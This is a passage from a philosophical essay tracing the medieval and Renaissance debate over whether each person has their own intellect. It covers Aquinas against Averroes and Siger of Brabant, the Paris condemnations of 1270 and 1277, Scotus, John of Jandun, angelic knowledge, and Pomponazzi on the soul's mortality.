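Since the wall is seen but does not see, Aquinas concludes that the girl would not understand either, and that the shared intellect would understand her phantasms. His earlier *Sentences* commentary has a short version of the argument, in which the separate intellect understands what Socrates imagines. *Contra Gentiles* uses a stone as the example and adds that Averroes reverses the proper order, because a knower is connected to an object through its power to know, while Averroes connects the girl to the power through the object.

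Aquinas needs only half of the conclusion, that the girl does not understand. This follows from her lacking the power to understand, whatever the object may be. The other half, that she or her phantasm would be what is understood, is doubtful. A wall is the object when somebody looks at it, but the girl is not the object when somebody thinks about triangles. Geometry is about triangles, and Aquinas himself insists later in the treatise that sciences are about the natures of things, not about species in the intellect.

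The wall argument still holds if the wall is replaced by a living animal, which answers the objection that a wall is too unlike a girl who can see, remember and make decisions. Suppose a hen is looking at a peacock's tail. The peacock has eyes, spreads his tail when he wants to, and may even notice her looking. He supplies everything she sees, but the act of seeing is still hers. Similarly, if the power to understand is outside the girl, her senses and imagination do not supply it. The cases do differ in one way, because the girl seems to find the understanding in her own experience, whereas the peacock does not find the hen's seeing in his.

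### What the two subjects explain

In the next chapter of the treatise, Aquinas raises objections about how many acts of understanding there are. Averroes had foreseen the most obvious one, that the fisherman should learn geometry whenever the girl does. The two-subject account answers it, and Aquinas more or less admits this when he says that phantasms distinguish the knowledge of two people who know different things. But he denies that phantasms can distinguish their knowledge when both understand the same thing at the same time. If many people shared one eye and it looked at one object, there would be one act of seeing. Likewise, if the girl and the boy share one intellect and both think of the triangle, there is one act of understanding. He argues that their phantasms cannot divide this act, because phantasms come before the act of understanding as colours come before the act of seeing.

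According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ogden argues convincingly that Averroes can deflect objections of this kind as well. For Averroes, a phantasm is one of the two things on which the act of understanding depends, not just a preliminary to it. If two pupils ask a teacher the same question at the same moment and he says "yes", he makes one sound but gives two answers. Averroes can likewise count two people's thoughts as one by the intellect in which they exist, and as two by the phantasms that give them their content.

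Averroes can explain ignorance by missing images, as with the fisherman, but disagreement is harder for him to explain. In the *Sentences* commentary, Aquinas observes that some people are wise and others foolish, and that one thing cannot have contrary perfections at once. Suppose the boy concludes that the angles of every triangle add up to three right angles, while the girl correctly concludes that they add up to two. Both judgements are universal, so if universal judgements exist in the shared intellect, it holds both at once. Averroes could reply that the boy's cogitative power has muddled his images and that no universal judgement has taken place in his case. Surprisingly, nobody would then ever believe a false generalization with the intellect.

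All these objections concern how one person's thoughts differ from another's. Answering them does not answer the wall argument, since the shared intellect might have one thought through the girl's images and another through the boy's while neither child understands. On Averroes's behalf, Brenet draws the same distinction between making a thought different from other thoughts and making it somebody's own.

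### Experience and ownership

"This man understands" might report an experience or state that the act of understanding belongs to the man. If it reports an experience, Averroes has to explain why the girl experiences herself as understanding triangles. If it is about ownership, he has to explain what makes the act rightfully hers. Ogden, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his book, thinks Aquinas is asking for both explanations, and for the one about ownership at least as much. This seems right, because Aquinas calls the sentence obvious, as one might call an experience obvious, but his conclusion that the intellect is in her as a form or a power requires the act to belong to her.

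Deborah Black argued in a 1993 article on consciousness and self-knowledge that Averroes can explain the experience, and Brenet has also defended him on this point. Taylor credits Black with showing that Bazán's verdict was unsound and that Aquinas's own theory of knowledge has significant difficulties. Averroes has good material for this defence. The girl is conscious, she calls up the image herself, and the image helps make the thought what it is. She could therefore be aware of understanding triangles even if the idea exists in an intellect that is not part of her.

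Aquinas infers directly from a person's experience of understanding that the power to understand is their own. In a passage of his *Summa theologiae* quoted in *Aquinas on Self-Knowledge*, Socrates perceives that he has an intellectual soul because he perceives that he understands. An Averroist can reply that Socrates may be unable to tell from this experience whose power is at work, just as people who feel warm cannot tell from the feeling alone whether the heat comes from their own bodies or from a stove.

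Aquinas also replies, more rudely, that anyone who defends the separate intellect must admit to understanding nothing and so to being unfit for the debate. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the quality of a proof depends on its steps, and an Averroist can hold that the shared intellect understands those steps through his images. But Averroes set out to explain how human beings understand. If his theory implies that they do not, he must explain why everybody supposes that they do.

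Brenet tries to explain ownership of thoughts by appealing to the will. He cites passages in which Averroes attributes producing and receiving ideas to the soul in us because both depend on our will. On this reading, a thought is mine because I start the process, so I am not just a support for images or an object. This distinguishes the girl from the wall but not from the peacock, which also displays its tail at will.

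In another passage that Brenet quotes, Averroes says that some ideas come to us through our will, while the first propositions, from which all other reasoning starts, come naturally, and we do not know when, from where or how. This is a problem for the criterion that willing makes a thought mine, because the thoughts that people grasp most easily would then not be theirs when they first occur. Averroes could say that people acquire them by using them at will. Aquinas would reject even this reply, because he places the will in the intellect, so if the girl's intellect were separate from her, her will would be separate from her too.

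### Acting by something outside oneself

An animal sees primarily by its own sight, and by sunlight only because it has sight. Sunlight makes colours visible to a creature that can see, but it does not make a wall see. So although the sun is not part of the animal, seeing by sunlight is not the counterexample it seems to be to the principle that a thing acts through its own form. Aquinas uses this example to concede that a single agent intellect for everybody would not be absurd, since one sun enables all animals to see, though each has its own sight.

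A borrowed saw is a better counterexample. The saw is not part of the carpenter, but the carpenter still does the cutting. Aquinas can answer with Aristotle's distinction between acts that produce something in another thing and acts that stay in whatever performs them. Cutting takes place in the wood, so a carpenter can do it with a tool. Seeing and understanding produce nothing in another thing and take place in whatever sees or understands. If the girl asks her brother to look over a fence for her, she benefits from his eyes, but he is the one who sees what is on the other side.

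Things can also pass on what they have. A fire heats a pan, and the pan heats the soup. Aquinas agrees that a heated thing heats other things, but only because of the heat now in it. A separate intellect could likewise make the girl understand by producing a power of understanding in her, and she would then have that power herself. Under the principle, she can have any amount of outside help as long as something in her does the understanding.

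Averroes also relies on the principle, even for understanding. In a passage of the Long Commentary that Brenet quotes, he reasons that we act by means of both intellects whenever we wish, that nothing acts except through its form, and that we must therefore attribute both intellects to ourselves. Aquinas uses much the same premises to argue that the intellect cannot be separate, whereas Averroes, who is sure that it is separate, infers that something separate can in some way be our form.

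### Whether something separate can be a person's form

Taylor takes this inference seriously in his defence of Averroes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that the two separate intellects are forms *for us* and operate within our souls, which would meet Aquinas's demand. In his 1999 article, Taylor describes the possible intellect as present in each person's soul "operationally", so it exists apart from the girl but acts in her. He thinks Aquinas never fully grasped this part of the theory.

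Taylor points out in *Aquinas's Conception of the Beatific Vision* that Aquinas, in the same *Sentences* commentary, rejects Averroes on ordinary knowledge but borrows his model to explain how human beings can see God. Aquinas could therefore hardly call the model nonsense. He thinks that no species could represent God adequately, so God's own essence takes the place of the species in the intellect of the person who sees him. Something separate then serves as a form for a human being, but that person still has their own intellect to receive it. Since Aquinas lets a separate substance replace only the species, and not the power to understand, his borrowing does not help Averroes answer the objection about the wall.

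Ogden rejects Taylor's defence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he grants that the separate intellects may perfect what is in a person's imagination. But he argues that they are not in the person as a soul is in a body or as heat is in a pan, and that calling them the person's forms uses "form" in a different sense. He also thinks Averroes probably shared Aquinas's view of what it takes for an act to belong to something. Averroes describes understanding as receiving ideas, and the shared intellect is what receives them. Ogden concludes that for Averroes, individual humans do not, strictly speaking, understand.

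He attributes to Averroes an error theory, which explains why people say something that is not strictly true. "The girl understands" would be like "the sun is rising". People who say the sun is rising have noticed something real and get the time right, but they are wrong about what is moving. People say the girl understands because the act happens when she wills it and draws on her images. On Ogden's reading, she is also conscious of the act, and people can reasonably call her rational.

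Ogden seems right that "form for us" does not give the girl a power of her own, but Averroes may not have accepted the error theory. If he thought that attributing understanding to people was only a manner of speaking, their willing it would have been reason enough to speak that way. But in the passage Brenet quotes, he adds the principle that nothing acts except through its form, which is a reason to think the attribution is true. He may have thought his account met the standard that Aquinas later said it failed.

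Even on Ogden's reading, the girl does a good deal herself. In *Je fantasme* (2016), Brenet asks what Averroes is doing in a Florentine fresco that shows him sitting with his elbow on a book and his chin in his hand. He answers in Latin, *hic homo cogitat*, "this man cogitates", and suggests that modern people have lost sight of this act because they have only the word "thinking". Cogitating is the girl's own act, since the power for it is in her brain. It lets her grasp *this three-sided figure*, but Aquinas's sentence is about grasping what any triangle is, so changing the verb to "cogitates" doesn't answer his objection.

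Aquinas has some trouble meeting his own standard. Brenet (2009), in *Thomas d'Aquin pense-t-il ?* ("Does Thomas Aquinas Think?"), asks whether Aquinas himself can justify "this man understands", given that he also says the soul thinks by itself. Aquinas holds that forms do not ordinarily act, so it is the hot thing that warms, not its heat. But he makes an exception for the human soul, which has an activity that does not involve the body. It then looks as if the girl's soul understands while the girl, who is soul and body together, does not. Replying to an awkward passage in Aristotle, Aquinas even suggests, as a fallback, that understanding belongs to the composite of soul and body only accidentally, because the phantasm is in a bodily organ. This is very close to what he finds inadequate in Averroes.

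Aquinas can give a better answer, that a part's act is the act of the whole when the whole is one being. A man sees because his eye sees. The girl's soul and body are one being, since her soul makes her body a living human body, whereas the girl and a separate intellect are two. This answer works if a form with a bodiless activity can make one being with a body, which Averroes denied. Some of Averroes's defenders in Aquinas's time tried to use the same answer for the separate intellect, claiming that it and the body are one in the way that a mover and the thing it moves are one.

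## Paris, 1265 to 1277: whether a person and a separate intellect make one thinker

Aquinas reports that some defenders of a separate intellect saw that images could not make the girl someone who understands, so they looked for a closer link between her and the intellect. They held that the intellect moves her body, and that a mover and the thing it moves form a whole. On their view, the intellect is therefore part of her, and she understands because it understands, just as she sees because her eye sees.

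They had a model in the heavens. Medieval Aristotelians believed that spheres carry the stars and planets around the earth, and that an immaterial intelligence moves each sphere. Some people were willing to say that the heavens understand, meaning that the intelligences do.

### Siger's intellect at work in the body

Siger of Brabant (c. 1240–1284) gave one version of this theory in *Questions on Book III of the De anima*, which *Querella antropológica siglo XIII* (Sánchez Sorondo, 1980) dates to before 1270. Siger taught in the arts faculty at Paris, whose masters lectured on Aristotle.

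Siger thinks people can find the intellect's activity in themselves. We know that every triangle has three angles, although nobody has seen every triangle. Sight never grasps anything so general, because it perceives colour only as the colour of a particular thing. He infers that a power in us grasps what all triangles have in common, and that this power cannot be material. He then has to explain in what sense this power is in us.

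Siger argues that the intellect perfects the body by its power, which means that it exists in its own right and cooperates with the body. He rejects the alternative, that the intellect perfects the body by its substance, giving the body existence and having no existence of its own. In his view, such an intellect would need a bodily organ and could never exist apart from the body.

Siger holds that an intellect is in a body by acting there. It moves the whole body, but it understands only in the part where imagination is at work. It has no organ in that part, but it "communicates" with imagination, which has one. When the girl draws a triangle, the intellect moves her arm, and when she thinks about triangles, it works with her image of one. Siger foresees the objection that the intellect would then be only a mover, like the intelligences that move the spheres. He replies that our intellect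 communicates with us more than they do with their spheres. But a rider also communicates a good deal with a horse without the two forming a whole, and Siger doesn't explain how much communication it takes to form one.

The girl's understanding comes and goes, so it is an accident, a feature that something can gain or lose without ceasing to exist. Siger calls it an accident of the whole composite in which the intellect shares. He says this in passing, while arguing that the intellect contains no matter, but the theory depends on it, because it makes the whole composite the thing that understands.

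That whole includes an intellect that the girl shares with everyone. Fordham University's *The general conflict between Aquinas and the Latin Averroists* traces this part of Siger's view to three conflicting propositions: matter divides one kind into many individuals, the human intellect has no matter, and there are as many human intellects as human beings. Siger rejects the third. He also argues that a kind has many members only because no single member could preserve it, whereas one eternal member could. He objects to Avicenna's view that each intellect goes with a particular body, arguing that immaterial intellects of one kind would all be equally good, so nothing would assign one to the girl and another to the boy.

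Siger openly accepts that understanding reverses the order found in sight, a point Aquinas had held against Averroes in *Contra Gentiles*. The girl has sight first, and colours reach her through it, but in Siger's view the intellect joins her because of her images. This explains why the fisherman learns nothing when she does. But it also means that she and the intellect become a whole only when it begins to work with her images, and Aquinas denies that working together is enough to make two things one.

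### What Socrates would be

Aquinas asks those who call the intellect a mover whether Socrates is the intellect, the living body it moves, or the composite of the two. He thinks they mean the composite, and he asks, as Aristotle does, what makes something with several parts one thing and not a heap. Contact or glue unites some things, but Aristotle explains the unity of a human being by saying that one component is matter and the other is its form. A mover and what it moves are two things, each with its own existence. Aquinas infers that if Socrates were composed of a mover and what it moves, he would not strictly be a being or belong to any species. Since only beings act, he would not do anything either.

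Aquinas gives the example of a sailor on a ship. When the sailor understands something, we say that the sailor understands it, not that the sailor and ship together do. For Aquinas, what a part does counts as done by the whole only if the whole is a single being. The girl and her eye are a single being, so the comparison with sight does not help anyone who holds that the girl and the intellect are two.

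A group can act without forming a single being, so the rule may seem too strict. Two men can carry a table that neither could lift alone, but each does some of the lifting. If one man lifts a table while the other only rests a hand on it, it would be odd to say that the pair is lifting it.

Siger could answer that the intellect and the girl are like the two men who both lift the table, because the intellect cannot think without her images. This is probably his best reply, and it resembles one that later philosophers made about computers, that a whole system can understand even if no part of it does. But then the pair understands only in the way that the two men carry the table. Neither man carries it alone, and the girl is only one member of her pair, so at most she could say "we understand". If Siger insists that "the girl" names the whole pair, then she and the boy share a part, the intellect,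 and he still has to explain what makes her one being.

Some people replied that the heavens understand through their movers, so a human being could too. Aquinas objected that this explains an easier case by a harder one, since we have to learn about higher intellects from our own.

### Why understanding does not pass on like motion

If Socrates is only the living body, a separate intellect can give him motion but not understanding. Motion, like cutting, takes place in the thing acted on, while understanding, like seeing, stays in whoever does it, which here is the intellect. Similarly, when a nurse pushes a patient in a wheelchair, the patient really moves, but if she reads a sign on the way, he has not thereby read it.

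Aquinas then supposes, for the sake of argument, that understanding does pass over to something else. Even so, a mover's characteristic action belongs to the mover and not to its instrument. We can say that a carpenter saws, although sawing is the saw's work, but we cannot say that the saw makes the bench. On the mover theory, the intellect is the user and the girl is the saw, so Averroes cannot defend the theory by comparing her to someone using a borrowed saw. Aquinas also compares understanding to building. The builder builds and the house is built, so the intellect would understand and Socrates would be understood, much as in the argument about the wall.

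Saying that the intellect passes understanding on to Socrates as a fire passes heat to a pan does not help either. Socrates would then have something of his own by which he understands, and that thing would be a possible intellect, given Aristotle's account of what it must be like.

These arguments succeed if Socrates is a body that an intellect moves, but they do not refute Siger's claim that understanding belongs to the composite. The case against him therefore depends on the rule about parts and wholes.

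If Socrates is the intellect alone, then he understands. Aquinas attributes to Plato the view that a person is a soul that wears a body like clothes. Aquinas has some sympathy for this view, because Aristotle says that a human being is above all intellect, as a state is above all its ruling part. But on this view, soul and body are no more one thing than a wearer and a tunic. The intellect moves the body through the will, so people who were only intellects could also leave their bodies at will. And if everyone had the same intellect, any two people would be the same person.

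### Praise and blame

Aquinas also has an argument about responsibility. Suppose the boy rubs out the girl's triangle from spite. We blame him because it was in his power not to, and he has that power through his will. Aquinas places the will in the intellect, partly because people can love or hate something universal. His example, from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, is that we hate robbers as a class, including robbers we will never meet. If the intellect is not truly one with the boy, neither is his will. He then has no control over what he does, nobody can praise or blame him, and there is no point in taking advice or passing laws.

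This is a serious problem for Siger, because a single intellect that moves everybody's body also moves the boy's hand. Averroes has a different problem, because he uses the will to explain why the girl thinks about triangles while the boy thinks about lunch. If that will is in the intellect they share, it cannot explain how they differ.

An Averroist could place the choice below the intellect, in desires guided by imagination and the cogitative power. Each person has these powers, and the boy needs no universal idea to want *this* triangle gone. That may be enough to blame him for spite. The account is less convincing for a judge who refuses a bribe because bribery is unjust, since she acts on a universal idea. The Averroist could therefore hold the individual partly responsible, but would have to place moral principles, and perhaps the decision to act on them, outside the person.

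### The lecturer who denied that people understand

Aquinas had told his opponents that they must either accept his conclusion or admit that they understand nothing, and at least one master was prepared to admit it. Pasnau's *Questions on De anima I–II* (2002) introduces a set of Paris lectures from around 1270 that survives in a single manuscript, apparently a student's unedited notes. The lecturer argues that all human beings share one intellect and that it does not join the body as form joins matter. He then accepts that human beings understand nothing and that only the separate intellect truly understands. Some scholars have identified him as Siger or as another arts master, Boethius of Dacia, but Pasnau sees no strong reason for either identification. In *The Cambridge Translations of Medieval Philosophical Texts*, which uses M. Giele's 1971 edition of the Latin, Pasnau calls him a devoted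 follower of Averroes's psychology.

He may not have been alone. The theologian Giles of Rome recalled that when he was a young bachelor at Paris, a great master held that human beings understand only in the way the heavens do, because a separate intellect does the understanding. *Disputation on the Unity of the Intellect* (Baumgarten 2003) quotes the passage, which does not name the master.

Denying that people understand is at least consistent. It rejects the first premise of Aquinas's argument, which he treats as obvious, but it also weakens the case for a separate intellect. Siger inferred that there is an immaterial power because we find in ourselves a grasp of what all triangles have in common. If no human being has this grasp, the lecturer needs another reason to think that anything understands universal ideas. He could say that we notice the understanding without knowing what is doing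 it, but noticing that an idea applies to all triangles seems to require understanding the idea.

On 10 December 1270, Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned thirteen propositions (van Nieuwenhove, *The Condemnations of 1277*). *De unitate intellectus* dates from the same year. In the Latin list in *Opposition to Averroïsm*, the first proposition is that all human beings have numerically one intellect, and the second is that the sentence "man understands" is false or improper. "Improper" means not strictly correct, so Tempier condemned both the lecturer's flat denial and the milder view that people understand only in a manner of speaking. The list also includes the proposition that the human will chooses out of necessity. It is evidence of what Tempier believed people were teaching, but it contains no arguments against the propositions.

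### Siger's later views and the condemnation of 1277

Siger kept trying to make the intellect belong more fully to the person. According to the encyclopedia article *Siger of Brabant*, he held in a lost work, *De intellectu*, that each person's intellective soul consists of the shared possible intellect and that person's own cogitative power. He could then say that there are many such souls and that each is the form of a human being. But if everyone shares one component, he still has to explain why the two components are one soul and not two things working together.

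In *De anima intellectiva*, from 1272 or 1273, Siger describes the intellect as united to the body "intrinsically" for its operation. Zedler, in *Intellect, Unity of*, thinks this may be a change of view or a clarification. The description partly answers the example of the sailor, because a sailor can look at the stars from the quay without his ship, but Siger's intellect needs images that only a living body can provide. Still, needing the body is different from being one with it, just as a book does not read merely because a reader needs it.

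In the same work, Siger says that one must hold to the faith on the separation and unity of the intellect, whatever philosophy concludes (Petagine 2024, *Francis of Marchia against the Unity of the Intellect*). Fernand van Steenberghen and his followers think that Siger gradually moved towards Aquinas's position, according to *The Commentator Vanishes* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026). Zedler holds that nobody can say Siger was converted unless a set of questions on *De anima* attributed to him proves authentic.

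According to the traditional account, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, Pope John XXI wrote to Tempier on 18 January 1277 about rumours of heresy and told him to find out where the errors were spreading. On 7 March, Tempier published a list of 219 propositions. Baumgarten counts at least twenty that state or imply the unity of the intellect.

Several of the condemned propositions closely describe the mover theory. De Wulf, in *History of Medieval Philosophy*, quotes the proposition that the intellect is the form of the body only as a sailor is of a ship. Others appear in the Latin text of the list, Stephanus's *Opiniones* (Stephanus is the Latin form of Tempier's first name). One says that the sensitive and intellective parts of a human being are united only in their operation, like an intelligence and its sphere. Another says that human beings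 understand only in the sense that the heavens do, because what acts is joined to them as a mover, which is almost exactly the opinion that Giles remembered. Tempier even condemned the claim that the intellect puts the body on and takes it off at will, which Aquinas had presented as an absurd consequence of identifying a person with the intellect.

Historians disagree about which of these masters were Averroists. The Philosophers' Magazine describes two camps. "Minimalists" hold that nobody in the thirteenth century followed Averroes in everything and that real Averroism began with John of Jandun. "Maximalists" also count people who adopted or adapted only some of his ideas. Hasse (2004) argues in *Attraction of Averroism* that medieval Averroism never became a school with professed members, and that belief in a shared intellect identified a movement only in the Renaissance.

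### Scotus and John of Jandun

The condemnations did not settle the philosophical question, even for people who agreed with Tempier. The Franciscan theologian John Duns Scotus (1265/66–1308) rejected Averroes harshly, calling him "accursed". But Petagine shows that Scotus also thought one common argument against Averroes was inadequate, namely that understanding is the operation proper to human beings and so must come from their own form. Scotus preferred to start from experience. He says that each of us experiences understanding in ourselves, as an activity that belongs to no organ. He argues that if the intellect were not our form, a human being would be an irrational animal with a nobler soul than the others. The anonymous lecturer might have accepted that description, and he could also have asked how Scotus can tell from the experience alone whose power is at work.

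In 1312 the Council of Vienne condemned any denial that the soul is the form of the body. Thomas Wylton, who debated the question at Paris between 1315 and 1317, still held that philosophy could not refute Averroes's account of the intellect and that only faith required rejecting it.

John of Jandun (1285–1328), a Paris arts master, defended Averroes at greater length. He took over Siger's idea that the intellect works from within the body. He distinguished a form that gives a body its existence from a form that operates inside a body, and he could call the intellect a human being's form only by widening the word to include the second kind. Aquinas's rule requires a form that makes body and soul one being by giving the body its existence, and Jandun did not claim that the intellect does this.

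Where Aristotle and Averroes conflicted with Christian doctrine, Jandun affirmed the doctrine but said he could not prove it. He accepted on the authority of scripture and miracles that the soul can suffer in fire and rejoin its body after death. Elsewhere he joked that if others knew how to prove such things, good for them. His readers could take this as sincere piety or self-protection, but either way he did not refute Averroes's arguments on philosophical grounds.

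## Understanding without a body, from Aquinas's angels to Pomponazzi

Aquinas thought that nobody in this life can understand anything without images, and that images need a bodily organ. But he also believed in angels, which have no bodies and understand far more than people do, so he did not think that understanding as such needs a body. The wall argument requires only that a knower have its own power to understand, and an angel has that power.

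### How an angel understands

The girl's possible intellect starts out empty, and she fills it with what she learns through her senses. Angels, according to Aquinas's *Summa theologiae*, have intelligible species from the moment God creates them. According to a note on a University of Notre Dame website, Aquinas supposed that God had stamped ideas of the rest of creation on each angel because an angel could not learn about it just by being conscious of its own nature. Scotus disagreed, and the question is very much open, according to the note.

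Since these ideas do not come from things, an angel needs neither senses nor phantasms. Casanova (2023), in *El intelecto*, adds that Aquinas came to see that angels need no agent intellect either. An angel's ideas are already intelligible, so an agent intellect would have nothing to do.

Angels also understand more with fewer ideas. *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, another part of the *Summa*, explains that an angel can understand at once everything that falls under one of its innate species, or ideas, but not things that fall under different ones. The girl has to learn about triangles, squares and pentagons one after another, while an angel might see what is true of each kind through a single idea of plane figures. It can even know the smudged triangle in the sand, because its ideas come from God, who causes individuals as well as kinds.

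An angel therefore gets both its power and its ideas from God. Aquinas still says that the angel understands, because the power is now in it, as heat from a fire is in a pan. So the wall argument does not depend on where ideas come from, since the angel understands without supplying any of its own content, and the wall does not see even though it supplies the content of an act of seeing.

### Why human beings need images

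Aquinas holds that a living person has to turn to phantasms to understand anything, even something already learned (question 84, article 7, of the *Summa*'s first part). When the girl thinks about triangles a week after her lesson, she still has to picture one. Aquinas says experience shows this, and he accepts that people cannot think properly when their senses are shut down or their imagination is disturbed.

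Later in the *Summa*, in New Advent's *Question 89. The knowledge of the separated soul*, Aquinas explains why an intellect without an organ should depend on images. Platonists thought the body merely got in the soul's way. Aquinas objects that the soul would then gain nothing from having a body, although matter exists for the sake of form. He thinks images help because human intellects are the weakest of all intellects. A weak pupil who hears a general principle often cannot see what follows from it until someone works through an example. Similarly, if God had given human souls the broad ideas that angels have, people would have only vague knowledge. The senses supply the detail they need.

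If the soul naturally uses images to understand, it seems unable to understand anything once the body has gone. Aquinas answers that how a thing acts depends on how it exists, and that the soul exists differently in a body than apart from it. After death it receives ideas through divine light, as angels do, but understands them only in a general and confused way. It also keeps the ideas it acquired in life, so the girl's soul would still know what a triangle is, whereas for Averroes a person loses the idea when the images decay. But her soul would know only individuals it has some connection to, such as earlier knowledge or affection, so it might know her brother but not a stranger.

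To show that the soul's nature stays the same, Aquinas compares it to a light body, which remains light when something holds it down. But a body held down only fails to rise, while the soul begins to understand in a new way. The soul's nature does not explain how it can do this without God's help. Aquinas says that this way of understanding is not unnatural, since God is the source of natural light as well as of grace. But he also says that understanding without phantasms is not natural *to the soul*.

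The girl may not understand after death, even if her soul does. Aquinas insists that a human being is not a soul alone, and that a soul without its body is an incomplete part of human nature. *Do We Know All after Death?* (Still, 2001) argues that on Aquinas's theory the soul without a body is no longer a person and has very little consciousness of itself as an individual, although it probably knows its own nature better than before. On this reading, "this man understands" stops being true at death, even though his soul still understands.

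### A separate intellect that needs someone else's images

Aquinas also uses angels to argue against Averroes. He says that if the possible intellect were a separate substance, it would always be understanding and would know itself directly. He adds that it would not be fitting for such an intellect to need our phantasms, because higher things do not depend on lower ones for their chief perfection, just as the stars do not depend on bodies on earth.

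This is a difficulty for Averroes, who holds that the shared intellect is joined to individual people through its need for images. If it could understand without images, it would understand triangles whether or not the girl had ever seen one, and nothing would make that understanding hers. But if it needs images, it is unlike every other separate substance.

Averroes can accept the second alternative. He had already called this intellect a fourth kind of being, and he could add that the lowest intellect needs help from what is below it, as Aquinas says of human souls. Aquinas would reply that needing a body suits a soul that exists in one, but not a substance that exists wholly apart from matter. That reply shows that Averroes's intellect is odd but not that it is impossible, and Aquinas himself calls the view only "improbable in the extreme".

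His second argument is about learning. An intellect keeps the ideas it receives, and nothing can receive what it already has. The teacher understood triangles before the girl did, so if they share an intellect, it had the idea before her lesson and could not get it from her. It could get an idea only from the first person to understand it. But if there have always been human beings, as Aristotle was thought to hold, nobody was the first, so the intellect has never acquired any idea from anyone's images.

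Aquinas considers whether the stored ideas might instead shine on the girl's phantasms, as if species in the eye lit up the colours on a wall. He objects that a phantasm is in a bodily organ and would receive this light in a bodily way, so the girl would still have nothing universal.

Averroes's best reply is that the intellect needs somebody's images, or phantasms, every time it understands an idea, not only when it first acquires it. The teacher's images can support the idea before the lesson and the girl's can support it afterwards, which explains why the intellect still needs her. But then nothing new enters the intellect when she learns, although Aristotle compares it to a tablet on which nothing is yet written. Averroes would have to say that the tablet is blank only with respect to her, while Aquinas thinks Aristotle is describing the intellect itself.

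### How an animal can have a power without an organ

Aquinas has to defend an exception of his own, because the girl is an animal and he says that one of her powers has no organ. Some opponents objected that a power cannot be more immaterial than the soul it belongs to, so a soul that is the form of a body should have only bodily powers.

Aquinas relies on his claim that the human soul, unlike most forms, has an existence of its own. He argues that things act according to how they exist, so the soul, which has an activity in which matter takes no part, must also exist in its own right. The living body then exists through the soul, not the other way round.

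Aquinas then uses the soul's independent existence to explain how the activity is possible. This is not circular, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. But Aquinas has no separate test for the soul's independence, as the doctor has for the infection, so his reply is only as strong as Aristotle's arguments that thinking has no organ.

The other difficulty, which led Siger to a single intellect, is how there can be many intellects if they contain no matter. Two triangles in the sand are two because each is in different sand, but neither the girl's intellect nor the boy's contains any matter to distinguish it. Some of Aquinas's opponents claimed that even God could not make many intellects of one kind. Aquinas replies that a thing can be an individual without matter, as an angel is, because by nature it does not exist in anything else.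 A human soul, however, is by nature the form of a body, so where there are many bodies there are many souls, each with its own intellect.

According to Fordham University, Aquinas avoids Siger's conclusion by reinterpreting the claim that the intellect is immaterial. Scotus instead denies that matter makes things individual. He holds that each thing has a "thisness", or *haecceity*, which is part of its form and distinguishes it from everything else of its kind. This lets him count immaterial intellects without mentioning bodies, but it requires an extra principle in every individual.

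Averroes's defenders can ask Aquinas how the two souls remain distinct after both children have died and neither soul has a body. Aquinas answers that each soul keeps the unity it had. This is reasonable, since two people from different villages do not become one person when the villages disappear. But it explains how the souls came to be two without explaining what distinguishes them now. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ogden thinks that views like this are defensible but have drawbacks, and that Averroes's theory is simpler and has fewer exceptions. On Ogden's own reading, though, Averroes's theory denies that the girl, strictly speaking, understands.

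### Pomponazzi: needing the body as an object

Aquinas suggested, as a fallback, that understanding involves the body only through its object, the phantasm. Pietro Pomponazzi (1462–1525), who taught philosophy at Padua and Bologna, used much the same distinction to argue that the soul is mortal.

Pomponazzi wrote *De immortalitate animae* (1516) to answer a former pupil who had asked what he thought about immortality, leaving revelation and miracles aside. Marenbon's *Italian universities, arts masters and interpreting Pomponazzi's De immortalitate animae* explains that he thought Aquinas had refuted the shared intellect so thoroughly that there was nothing to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pietro Pomponazzi* quotes him as calling Averroes's view "monstrous". So he agreed with Aquinas that the girl has an intellect of her own.

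He then distinguished two ways of depending on a body. A power needs the body as its *subject* if it works in a bodily organ. It needs the body as its *object* if the body must supply what it works on. Sight depends on the body in both ways, and the intelligences that move the heavens depend on it in neither. Human understanding has no organ, but it cannot take place without a phantasm. In steps, his main argument is roughly this:

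1. A soul can exist apart from the body only if it can do something apart from the body.
2. The only thing a human soul might do apart from the body is understand.
3. Human understanding always needs a phantasm.
4. A phantasm needs a bodily organ.
5. So the human soul cannot exist apart from the body.

Pomponazzi therefore calls the soul mortal without qualification. He allows that it is immortal in a qualified sense, because understanding itself is not a bodily act. He also thinks people grasp universals only in relation to particular things, so the girl understands what any triangle is only by imagining a particular one.

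Aquinas and Pomponazzi could both cite the opening of *On the Soul*, where Aristotle says that the soul can exist separately if it has some activity of its own (403a). Aquinas thinks understanding is such an activity because it has no bodily organ. Pomponazzi prefers Aristotle's nearby remark that thinking cannot occur without a body if it is imagination or depends on imagination.

Aquinas would deny that step 3 applies to souls after death. He can fairly say that the evidence for it, including the effects of injuries that Pomponazzi mentions, comes only from living people. But he has no evidence that souls understand in another way after death, which he explains by divine light. If we set revelation aside, as the pupil asked, Pomponazzi has the stronger argument. Agostino Nifo, Pomponazzi's rival at Padua, replied instead that people can understand without phantasms. That would rule out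 step 3 entirely, but it makes it harder to explain why injuring an organ of imagination disrupts thought.

Pomponazzi also used one of Aquinas's favourite texts against him, Aristotle's remark that man and the sun generate man. Aquinas cites it to show that the human form is in matter even though its highest power is separate. Pomponazzi infers that nature generates the soul, and that whatever nature generates must perish. He adds that if the world is eternal and every soul survives, there must now be infinitely many souls, which Aristotle would not allow. Aquinas had already addressed this objection by reporting the Persian theologian al-Ghazali's answer that there can be infinitely many things if they have no order among them. He also observed that the problem would not arise for Catholics, who believe that the world had a beginning.

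In his last chapter, Pomponazzi says that reason cannot prove the soul mortal or immortal, and that faith settles the matter in favour of immortality. Because he had argued at length for mortality and never answered those arguments, some readers think he wrote this only to protect himself. According to Marenbon, most leading scholars now accept, with varying qualifications, that he was sincere. Either way, his treatise shows that a person could have their own power to understand without an immortal soul.

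### Two ways of lacking a body

A living body, a source of images and a power of one's own are therefore three separate requirements.

| | Has a living body | Needs images to understand | Has its own power to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl, for Aquinas and Pomponazzi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her soul after death, for Aquinas | No | No | Yes |
| An angel, for Aquinas | No | No | Yes |
| The shared intellect, for Averroes | No | Yes, from human beings | Yes |

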